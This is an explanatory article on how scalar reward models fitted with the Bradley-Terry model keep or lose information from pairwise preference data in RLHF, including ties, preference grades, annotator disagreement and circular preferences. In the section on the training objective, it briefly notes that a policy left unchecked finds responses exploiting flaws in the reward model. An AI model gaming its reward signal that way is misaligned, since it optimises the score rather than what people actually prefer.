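# What a scalar reward model keeps and loses from pairwise preferences

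## How pairwise judgments become a reward score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Companies that train language models fit reward models to pairwise judgments, in which a person or an AI system reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. This process is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

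Judges compare two responses, but the training algorithm needs a separate number for each response. Converting comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how judgments behave, usually the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the judgments follow the model, the scores preserve how often each response beats each of the others. The fitting procedure still returns a score for every response when they don't, but the scores lose some of the structure in the judgments.

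*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to modern neural networks. The researchers wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on goals that nobody had a good reward function for, such as a backflip. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose between them, and about an hour of this was enough to teach the backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons because people in some domains found them easier to give than absolute scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

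Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Their recipe became standard, but it is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places it beside imitation of good answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference training covers the rest, mostly matters of style and judgment where no answer is simply correct.

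### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers start with a language model trained to imitate demonstrations of good answers. They collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of a single comparison in their statistical survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred GPT-4's answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the winner and the loser.

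Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts for this stage. To save time, they asked each contractor to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and treated them as separate observations, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

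The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, the better response would win about 84% of comparisons. So the quantity to model is the probability that one response beats another for the same prompt (the *win probability*), rather than a fixed verdict.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. According to Liu and colleagues, the internal summary of a prompt and response in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters is a list of 4,096 numbers, which the new layer reduces to one.

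In the second stage the language model goes by the name of *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward the responses that scored well. Left to itself this process tends to find responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The training objective is

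average score − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference model)

where β sets how much drift costs. The divergence is a specific quantity, the KL divergence, which a calculation below makes concrete.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The model is easiest to state in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A response that wins 80% of the time has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. A response that wins half the time has log-odds of 0, and one that wins 20% of the time has log-odds of about −1.39.

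Bradley-Terry assumes that the log-odds of one response beating another equal the difference of their scores. Writing r(A) for the score of response A,

ln [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = r(A) − r(B)

or, solved for the probability,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 1.39 between the scores thus predicts an 80% win rate. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. The Bradley-Terry model itself began with chess. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits Ernst Zermelo with the first version in 1928, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered independently.

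Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. In practice developers minimize the *logistic loss*, which for one comparison is

−ln P(chosen beats rejected)

with the probability computed from the two scores. Suppose the gap between A and B is currently 1.39. A judgment for A costs −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and a judgment for B costs −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Each judgment also moves the scores, by an amount proportional to how surprising it was. One for A widens the gap with a force of 0.2, and one for B narrows it with a force of 0.8. If judges choose A in 80% of comparisons the two effects cancel, and the gap stays where it is. This is how yes-or-no labels can recover a graded probability, provided there are enough of them.

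Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula, adding a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Without this change, the formula predicts that the worse option almost never wins when the gap is large enough, but people make careless mistakes even when the answer is obvious. The change caps any predicted win probability at 95%.

The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every response's score leaves those differences unchanged, along with the predicted probabilities and the loss, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the scores. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

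Judges compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would also leave the loss unchanged. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a tax question scores 5, it does not follow that the tax answer is better. The network shares its parameters across all prompts, so it will give each prompt's responses some overall level of score, but the comparisons do not determine that level. The unit of the scale is not arbitrary, however, because doubling every score would turn the 80% prediction into 94%.

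For any three responses A, B and C, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, because log-odds are differences of scores and adding log-odds multiplies the odds. Hamilton and colleagues trace this condition to the statistician I. J. Good, who derived the whole model from it in 1955. Three responses have three pairwise win probabilities but only two independent score gaps, so any two of the probabilities determine the third.

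### Relatives in psychology and testing

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) introduced a psychological predecessor of Bradley-Terry for measuring qualities with no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone assumed that an observer's impression of a specimen varies between occasions, following a normal curve around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. In Case V, the simplest of the law's five versions, every specimen has the same amount of variation, and the distance between two specimens follows directly from how often the observer picks one over the other. As in Bradley-Terry, the origin of the scale is arbitrary.

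Replacing the normal curve in Case V with a logistic one gives the Bradley-Terry model. The change makes little numerical difference, since the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere after rescaling, as Andrich notes in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978). A more important simplification is that Case V, unlike Thurstone's fuller versions, doesn't let an ambiguous specimen scatter more widely than a plain one. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", and the standard reward model makes the same simplification.

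Thurstone's law in its basic form concerns one observer who judges each pair many times. Thurstone thought it reasonable to extend the law to a group in which each member judges each pair once, so long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens. A reward model's data come from many judges, who may well be split in this way.

The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for educational testing, is also related to Bradley-Terry. In this model, the log-odds that a candidate passes a test equal the candidate's ability minus the test's difficulty. Ability is a *latent trait*, an unobserved quantity inferred from responses. If we compare two candidates using only the tests that exactly one of them passes, the difficulty cancels, and the probability that the first candidate is the one who passed depends on the two abilities exactly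 as in Bradley-Terry. Andrich showed that Case V with a logistic curve and the Rasch model lead to the same equation for placing items on a scale. In this sense, a reward score measures a latent trait, so the psychometric question of whether a single trait explains the answers also applies to reward scores.

### KL divergence, in the fit and in the policy

The *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, which is treated as the true one. It is the average of the logarithm of each outcome's true probability divided by its approximate probability, with each outcome weighted by its true probability. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

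Say judges choose A over B 80% of the time and a model predicts an even contest. The divergence is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits per comparison

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted distributions is zero only when the two match. Its value depends on which distribution is the true one. If a contest is even and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is 0.322 bits, but if the true probability is 80% and the model predicts an even contest, it is 0.278 bits.

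KL divergence is the part of the average logistic loss that better predictions could remove. Measured in bits, the average loss of a model that predicts 50% is exactly 1. A model that predicts the correct 80% still has an average loss of 0.722 bits, because the judgments themselves are unpredictable, and the difference is the 0.278 just computed. So minimizing the logistic loss finds the scores whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the actual win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. With unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of score for each response, any divergence that remains at the best possible scores is due to the Bradley-Terry assumption itself.

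In the second stage of training, the same formula measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and the trained policy produces A 80% of the time, the drift is 0.278 bits. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the policy that would exactly maximize the penalized objective. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Rescaling cancels any constant added to every score for a prompt, so the undetermined level does not affect the policy.

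The outcome also depends on the penalty strength, β. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and A scores 1.39 higher than B, the optimal policy with β = 1 (and the penalty in natural-logarithm units) produces A 80% of the time, which happens to match how often the judges prefer A. With β = 0.5 it produces A 94% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it produces B about once in a million. The judges' views are the same in all three cases. Halpern and colleagues note that a small error in the scores can grow in the same way. Actual training only approximates the optimal policy.

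### Two tables that no scores reproduce

A *preference table* gives the win probability for every compared pair in a set of responses. The Bradley-Terry model is correctly specified if some set of scores reproduces the table exactly. Otherwise it is *misspecified*, and more data will not fix that. Two invented tables for three responses, A, B and C, show different ways the model can be misspecified. Each entry is the probability that the response in the row beats the one in the column.

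**Table 1: a circular preference**

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |

**Table 2: a clear majority order**

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 0.9 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |

In Table 1, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, so no set of scores can either. The majorities in Table 2 rank A first, B second and C third, but Bradley-Terry scores can't match its probabilities. The odds are 1.5 for A over B and 9 for B over C, so Bradley-Terry requires odds of 13.5 for A over C. That is a win probability of 0.93, while the table has 0.6. Fitted scores can therefore only approximate either table, and in Table 2 they don't preserve even the majority order.

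### Where information can go missing

The tables assume that the win probabilities are known, but a real dataset may contain only one judgment per pair, with no record of the judge's reasons. Researchers therefore need to establish what the judgments contain before fitting a model. This depends on how the comparisons were collected, who made them, and what was discarded.

Without training a model, one can calculate from a preference table which features survive in the best-fitting scores. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things a reward model compresses into one number. Whether they fit in one number depends on how judges trade them off.

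Lambert warns that developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately, which is not the same as training it to produce a good policy. Halpern and colleagues likewise observe that a reward model can combine people's judgments in a desirable way and still lead to a policy that does not. A policy can also combine judgments in a desirable way without a reward model that does, because it does not have to come from a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains the policy on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model, though it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

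## What is lost before any score is fitted

Some of the loss that researchers attribute to reward models happens earlier, when someone designs the annotation form and decides which answers to keep. A judge may find A slightly better than B, feel unsure, and choose B the following week. The usual record of a winner and a loser shows none of this. Methods that skip the reward model lose the same information because they train on the same records.

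### Forced choices

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a form with no option for a tie. Annotators chose one of six answers, from Response 1 being much better to Response 2 being much better, or declared both responses invalid. The researchers wanted to discourage neutral answers and make annotators look harder for small differences. The annotators also rated each response separately on a five-point scale. The form did bring out some differences that these ratings missed, since annotators still leaned consistently toward one response in 45.5% of the cases where the two ratings were equal.

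If undecided annotators choose at random, their votes split evenly, so a forced choice pulls the fitted score gap toward zero and adds noise but no bias. They may instead follow something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses. In this dataset the second response won 41.6% of tasks and the first won 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points, of which verdicts of "slightly better" account for 3.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favor whatever they read last.

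In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models judge 29 closely matched pairs of responses, 50 times each. When the models scored the responses separately, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yet when they had to pick the better response, their individual choices matched their own majority choice for that pair about 86% of the time. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices overstate small differences. Given the HelpSteer2 result, direct comparisons may also pick up differences too fine for a rating scale.

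Rankings restrict the answers further. The contractors who ranked responses for Ouyang and colleagues couldn't report a circular preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

### Ties

People often choose a tie when they have the option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, 148 were ties. In arena-style evaluations, where users vote between two models' answers, 30–40% of votes are ties, according to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, so developers often drop them.

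Suppose 40 of 100 judges prefer A, 10 prefer B and 50 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 80% of the time and the gap between the fitted scores is 1.39. The gap would be the same if 80 judges had preferred A and 20 had preferred B. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 65% and a gap of 0.62.

The right figure depends on how ties arise. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, a response wins only if it beats the other by more than some threshold:

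P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) − t))

Here t is the threshold. Swapping A and B in the formula gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. For the 100 judges above, this model gives a gap of 0.90 and a threshold of 1.30. Under its assumptions, dropping ties always exaggerates the gap, by up to a factor of two. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) derives a correction for datasets that lack ties, but users of the correction have to choose the threshold without any ties to estimate it from.

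In an alternative model by Roger Davidson, ties leave the ratio of wins to losses unchanged, so dropping them wastes data but does not bias the score gap between two responses. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds both models into DPO. In both versions, wins widen the gap and ties narrow it.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, measured what ties add. They trained small reward models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, using labels from a larger reward model instead of people. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out pairs rose only from 93.6% with no ties to 94.7% when a quarter of the training pairs were ties. The average loss against the larger model's probabilities fell much further, from 6.48 to 0.60. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.69, so the model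 trained without ties got the size of the gaps badly wrong even though it ordered most pairs correctly. Training only on ties gave an accuracy of 48%.

However, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found that ignoring draws when updating models' ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1–3% in three real-world arena datasets. An arena rating describes a model across all questions, though, and a draw may only mean that the question was too easy to show which model is better. A reward model scores responses to one prompt, where a tie is direct evidence that two responses are about equally good.

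### Strength of preference

Developers often ask annotators how much better the winner is, then discard the answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, whose developers collected four grades, merged "significantly better" with "better", and threw out the pairs with weaker grades.

The grades seem to indicate how firm a judgment is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%), including 34 of the 46 where they had first called a response "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). Some of the changed answers may have been ties, which the form allowed. The sample is small, and even if we treat the comparisons as independent, a 95% interval for the difference between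 the two rates runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to test their models.

Dropping the slight preferences is one response to their unreliability. Liu and colleagues proposed keeping them and treating each grade as a probability. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, and so on down to 0. Writing z for this number, the loss for one comparison is

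−z ln P(A beats B) − (1 − z) ln P(B beats A)

A label of 1, as in ordinary training, pushes the score gap upward without limit, while a label of 0.75 pulls it toward ln 3 (about 1.10), where the predicted win probability is 75%.

The method assumes that the average grade across the population of judges equals the true win probability. If A's true win probability is 0.8, a binary label is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, while a label with a tie option might be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%. Both average 0.8, but the variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06. With unlimited data, both kinds of label lead to the same scores, so under this assumption the benefit of grades is that developers need fewer judgments. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

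They tested the idea with the same kind of simulated labels. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. Training on the exact probabilities gave 81.9%. On held-out pairs from the training data, the total improvement was only about half a point. The simulated labels satisfy the assumption about averages by construction, so these results don't show whether human grades do.

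Results with human grades are more mixed. The developers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin from the score gap before computing the loss, using a larger margin for stronger preferences. Wang and colleagues compared this with multiplying the loss by the grade, which ranged from 1 to 3. Their 70-billion-parameter models scored 91.5 on RewardBench without grades, 91.5 with margins and 92.7 with multiplied losses.

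Both methods need someone to decide what each grade is worth. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learn this from the data in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Cut-off points divide the range of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and training adjusts the cut-offs along with the scores. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for plain Bradley-Terry. The average size of the score gap among the errors fell from 3.827 to 0.501. The error counts are the safer comparison, because training also penalizes large cut-offs, and this penalty can shrink the whole scale.

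The best version of the method came first in 7 of 12 combinations of base model, training data and benchmark, so it doesn't always beat hand-set margins. It predicted preference strength better than the older methods. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained models with the older methods and fitted cut-offs afterward, the best figures were 16.1% and 48.7%, though 78.1% of the older soft-label model's predictions fell within two grades.

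Annotators may also use the same scale differently. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) therefore propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. They had GPT-4.1 answer this question for randomly matched preferences and used the weaker preference's gap as a margin for the stronger one. The resulting policy beat an ordinary DPO policy in 62.2% of comparisons, compared with 56.9% for a policy trained with margins from numerical scores. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, and the experiment included no human judgments of strength.

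### The judge's identity

Suppose A wins 70% of judgments against B. Perhaps 70% of judges always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or perhaps every judge wavers and picks A 70% of the time. Both cases give the same win probability and the same fitted scores. If the judges answered again, all of them would repeat their choices in the first case, but only 58% would in the second. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs to repeat questions and record which answers came from the same judge.

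In real data, individual raters waver, and raters also differ from one another in taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM participant who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they compared each annotator's ratings of prompts that differed only in wording, and 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. The inconsistent annotators rated harm 13.2 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. These were also ratings of single items, so pairwise comparisons may behave differently.

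*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement between annotators. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair, 39% of pairs had annotators on opposite sides, after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2 the figure was 24%. In the samples of these pairs that the researchers read, length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response played a part in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore did not come from carelessness, and pooling these annotators' judgments changes what a score means.

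Public datasets differ in how much of this others can study. HelpSteer2 first included only average scores and later added the individual annotations, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes, but without annotator IDs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses each annotation's position in the list, though the same position may refer to different people. The Community Alignment dataset distinguishes between annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports 3,603 annotators in five countries, who made a median of 67 comparisons each and were told to give their own opinion instead of following a rubric.

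### One label per pair

A single label gives very little information about a win probability. One win for A is only 1.7 times as likely when A's true win probability is 95% as when it is 55%. If a reward model were fitted to that label alone, minimizing the logistic loss would widen the gap between A's score and B's without limit in both cases. Generalization restrains the gap because a reward model gives similar scores to similar texts, so the labels on other pairs also affect the gap for this one.

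Generalization works only if the texts show which pairs are contentious. For example, the better response might have a 75% chance of winning each pair in one set of 1,000, while in another set of 1,000 it has a 55% chance on half the pairs and a 95% chance on the other half. With one label per pair, both sets should yield about 750 wins for the better response. If nothing in the texts separates the 55% pairs from the 95% pairs, adding more pairs won't help. A second, independent label on each pair would help, because the two labels would agree on 62.5% of pairs in the uniform set and 70.5% in the mixed one.

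Estimating the probability for a particular pair takes many more labels. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs, with ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. With 25 labels, the standard error for a pair with a 55% preference probability is about 10 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from a pair at 95%. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their labels were spread almost evenly over all the available answers.

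Jiang and colleagues also compared the labels with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores correlated less with average human preferences on pairs where people disagreed or found the responses similar. Part of that drop is expected, because any correlation weakens when the differences to be predicted are small. The prompts were chosen because they have many good answers, so ordinary data should show less disagreement.

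Developers who do collect several labels often reduce them to one. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators per pair, averaged the three most similar answers, and removed the pairs where even these were far apart or averaged close to zero. The last step alone removed 22% of the samples. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 (1 is perfect), largely because the disagreements had been removed. A model trained on the remaining pairs has few examples of two responses that are about equally preferred. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref. With majority labels, the models predicted an average win probability of 66% on pairs that most annotators had called ties. Training on every label separately lowered this to 58%.

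Extra labels from AI judges cost little, and they are needed because a judge's verdicts vary between runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3, the most consistent judge it tested on the MT-Bench questions, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. Repeated runs measure a judge's randomness, not whether people would agree with it.

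### What to record

- **The original answer, including ties and "neither":** allows a comparison of models for ties, and a check on how much dropping them changes the scores.
- **The strength of the preference, with the exact wording of the scale:** allows ordinal regression and a test of whether strong preferences are more repeatable.
- **An anonymous code for each judge:** allows estimates of individual reliability and a search for groups with different tastes. Background information, where judges consent to it, also allows reweighting toward a target population.
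- **Every label separately, with several judges on at least a sample of pairs:** allows estimates of win probabilities with error margins.
- **Some repeats by the same judge, days apart, with dates:** separates wavering from disagreement and shows how accurately any model could predict that judge.
- **The order in which the responses appeared:** allows a correction for position.
- **A code for each response, with some sets of three or more compared in every pairing:** allows a test for circular preferences, which rankings and isolated pairs rule out.

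## What the fitted scores keep and what they discard

Suppose developers have enough judgments to know every win probability in a preference table almost exactly, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the table. Fitting the model still gives definite scores. These depend on the win probabilities and also on how often each pair appears in the data, which has nothing to do with anyone's preferences.

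### The closest Bradley-Terry table

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset and make no assumption about scores. Write P(x, A, B) for the share of training records in which the prompt is x, A won and B lost. The *conditional preference distribution* is the probability that A wins, given that the judge saw A and B:

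P(x, A, B) / [P(x, A, B) + P(x, B, A)]

For a single prompt, this is the preference table, with a gap wherever judges never compared a pair. The fitted scores also predict preferences for those pairs, but the data contain nothing to check the predictions against.

Bradley-Terry scores fit the distribution exactly if and only if each response has some positive number h such that, for every compared pair,

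P(x, A, B) / P(x, B, A) = h(x, A) / h(x, B)

The score is then the natural logarithm of h. This restates the multiplication rule for odds, which the data in Tables 1 and 2 both violate.

Data can satisfy the condition for reasons that have little to do with judgment. Suppose every chosen response in a synthetic dataset is drawn from a strong model and every rejected response is drawn independently from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry then fits perfectly, and that a response's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. A response that the strong model writes four times as often as the weak one scores 1.39, whether or not anyone would prefer it. A perfect fit is therefore evidence that one number per response describes the labels, but not that the number measures quality.

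The main theorem shows that when the condition fails, minimizing the logistic loss still gives the closest table, in KL divergence, that any scores can produce. The divergence weights each pair by how often judges compared it, so the closest table depends on the mix of comparisons.

To test this, the researchers altered a Bradley-Terry table so that no scores fitted it exactly, but the original remained its closest Bradley-Terry table. They then trained small networks on samples from each table. With 128 comparisons, the learned scores had a root-mean-square error of about 0.25 for both tables. With 131,072, the error was 0.10 for the original table and 0.07 for the altered one. The error in the win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original table, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered one. More data would probably reduce the 6.6 slightly, but the theorem implies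 a floor above zero.

### Win totals survive the fit

It is possible to say exactly which feature of a preference table the scores preserve, at least when each response has its own free score. Each judgment pushes one score up and the other down, and at the minimum of the loss the pushes on every response cancel. Writing n(A, j) for the number of times judges compared A with response j, this means

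sum over j of n(A, j) × [actual P(A beats j) − predicted P(A beats j)] = 0

In other words, the model predicts the right total number of wins for every response. Hamilton and colleagues call this the retrodictive criterion.

In a balanced dataset, where judges compare every pair equally often, a response's total wins are proportional to its average win rate. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win probability against every common opponent and is favored over the lower-scoring response. The scores must therefore rank the responses by average win rate. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves this equivalence and credits it to a 2024 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues. A Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter places it above a rival, gives the same ranking.

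In Table 1 every response wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. In fact, one response in each pair wins with probability 2/3. The judgments are therefore somewhat predictable, but the scores keep none of that information, a loss of 0.082 bits per comparison.

In Table 2, the average win rates are 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.25 for C. With C's score set to zero, the fitted scores are 1.03 for A and 1.17 for B.

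**Table 3: the Bradley-Terry fit to Table 2**

| Pair | Actual win probability | Fitted win probability | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.054 |
| A over C | 0.600 | 0.736 | 0.063 |
| B over C | 0.900 | 0.764 | 0.089 |

The average loss is 0.069 bits. For each of A, B and C, the fitted probabilities add up to the same total as the actual ones, which is 1.2 for A. But the scores put A second, even though it is the *Condorcet winner*, meaning that it beats each rival by majority. B loses to A but ranks first because it beats C more heavily than A does.

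The scores don't preserve which opponents each response beat. The fit lowers A's chance of beating B, B's chance of beating C, and C's chance of beating A by 0.136 each. These errors cancel for each response, so its total wins don't change. The scores would be the same if A and B were even, A beat C 70% of the time, and B beat C 80% of the time.

A 1963 result by Bühlmann and Huber, which Hamilton and colleagues reproduce, shows this for individual judgments. Suppose a dataset contains one judgment for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A. Reversing all three leaves every item's win total unchanged, so the fitted scores don't change either. Bühlmann and Huber also proved the converse, that if each win probability depends only on the strengths of the two items, and the win totals contain all the information about those strengths, then the model must be Bradley-Terry.

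Many tables share the same win totals, and the fit selects the least predictable one. *To stay discovered* (2018) explains this using entropy, the average unpredictability of an outcome. Among tables with the same average win rates, the one with the highest entropy has Bradley-Terry form. The judgments in Table 2 have an entropy of 0.8036 bits per comparison, and those in its fitted version have 0.8724. The difference equals the loss of 0.069 bits. The predictions of a reward model fitted to Table 2 are therefore less confident on average than they should be, although its prediction for A over C is too confident.

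### Sampling can change the ranking

The mix of comparisons affects the fitted scores only when the model is misspecified, meaning that no set of scores reproduces the preference table exactly. If some set does, those scores are the best fit for every pair at once, however often each pair is compared.

Suppose judges keep the same preferences but compare A with B more often than they compare the other two pairs in Table 2. If they compare A with B 1.5 times as often, A and B tie at 1.10. Above that ratio A ranks first, and at three times as often, A scores 1.19 and B scores 1.01.

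The ranking from Table 1 is even more fragile, because which option comes first depends on how often judges compare each pair. If they compare A and B twice as often as the other pairs, A comes first with a score of 0.13, followed by C with 0 and B with −0.13, even though C beats A two times in three. Doubling the comparisons between B and C instead puts B first, and doubling those between C and A puts C first.

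A developer who knows the counts can undo an imbalance by weighting each comparison inversely to how often its pair occurs, which restores the ranking by average win rate. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss can instead make the fitted ranking agree with the majority preferences, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). In Table 2, giving the A–B comparisons more than 1.5 times the weight of the others has this effect. Weighting by pair requires data in which pairs recur, but most preference datasets contain each pair only once.

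### The part of the log-odds that scores cannot express

Win totals explain how the fit ranks responses. Log-odds make it easier to see how much the fit loses, because the fitted log-odds for any pair must equal the difference between the two responses' scores.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) splits any table of pairwise strengths into a part that scores can express and a remainder. The method chooses the scores whose differences best fit the log-odds by least squares, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. The remainder is cyclic, meaning that for each response, the remainders across its pairs sum to zero when weighted the same way. The two parts are orthogonal, so their weighted sums of squares add up to that of the original log-odds.

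The simplest sign of a remainder is a nonzero *cycle sum*, the sum of the log-odds around a closed loop of comparisons. If the log-odds are score differences, they cancel around any loop and the sum is zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, some set of scores fits exactly. Checking the triangles is enough when judges have compared every pair, but not always when some are missing. Jiang, Lim and colleagues draw an example in which every triangle is consistent but a loop of six items is not.

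For three responses and balanced data, the remainder is one third of the cycle sum on each side of the triangle.

**Table 4: the log-odds of both tables, split in two**

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Cycle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Table 1, log-odds** | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.079 |
| Score part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclic remainder | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.079 |
| **Table 2, log-odds** | 0.405 | 2.197 | −0.405 | 2.197 |
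| Score part | −0.327 | 1.465 | −1.138 | 0 |
| Cyclic remainder | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.732 | 2.197 |

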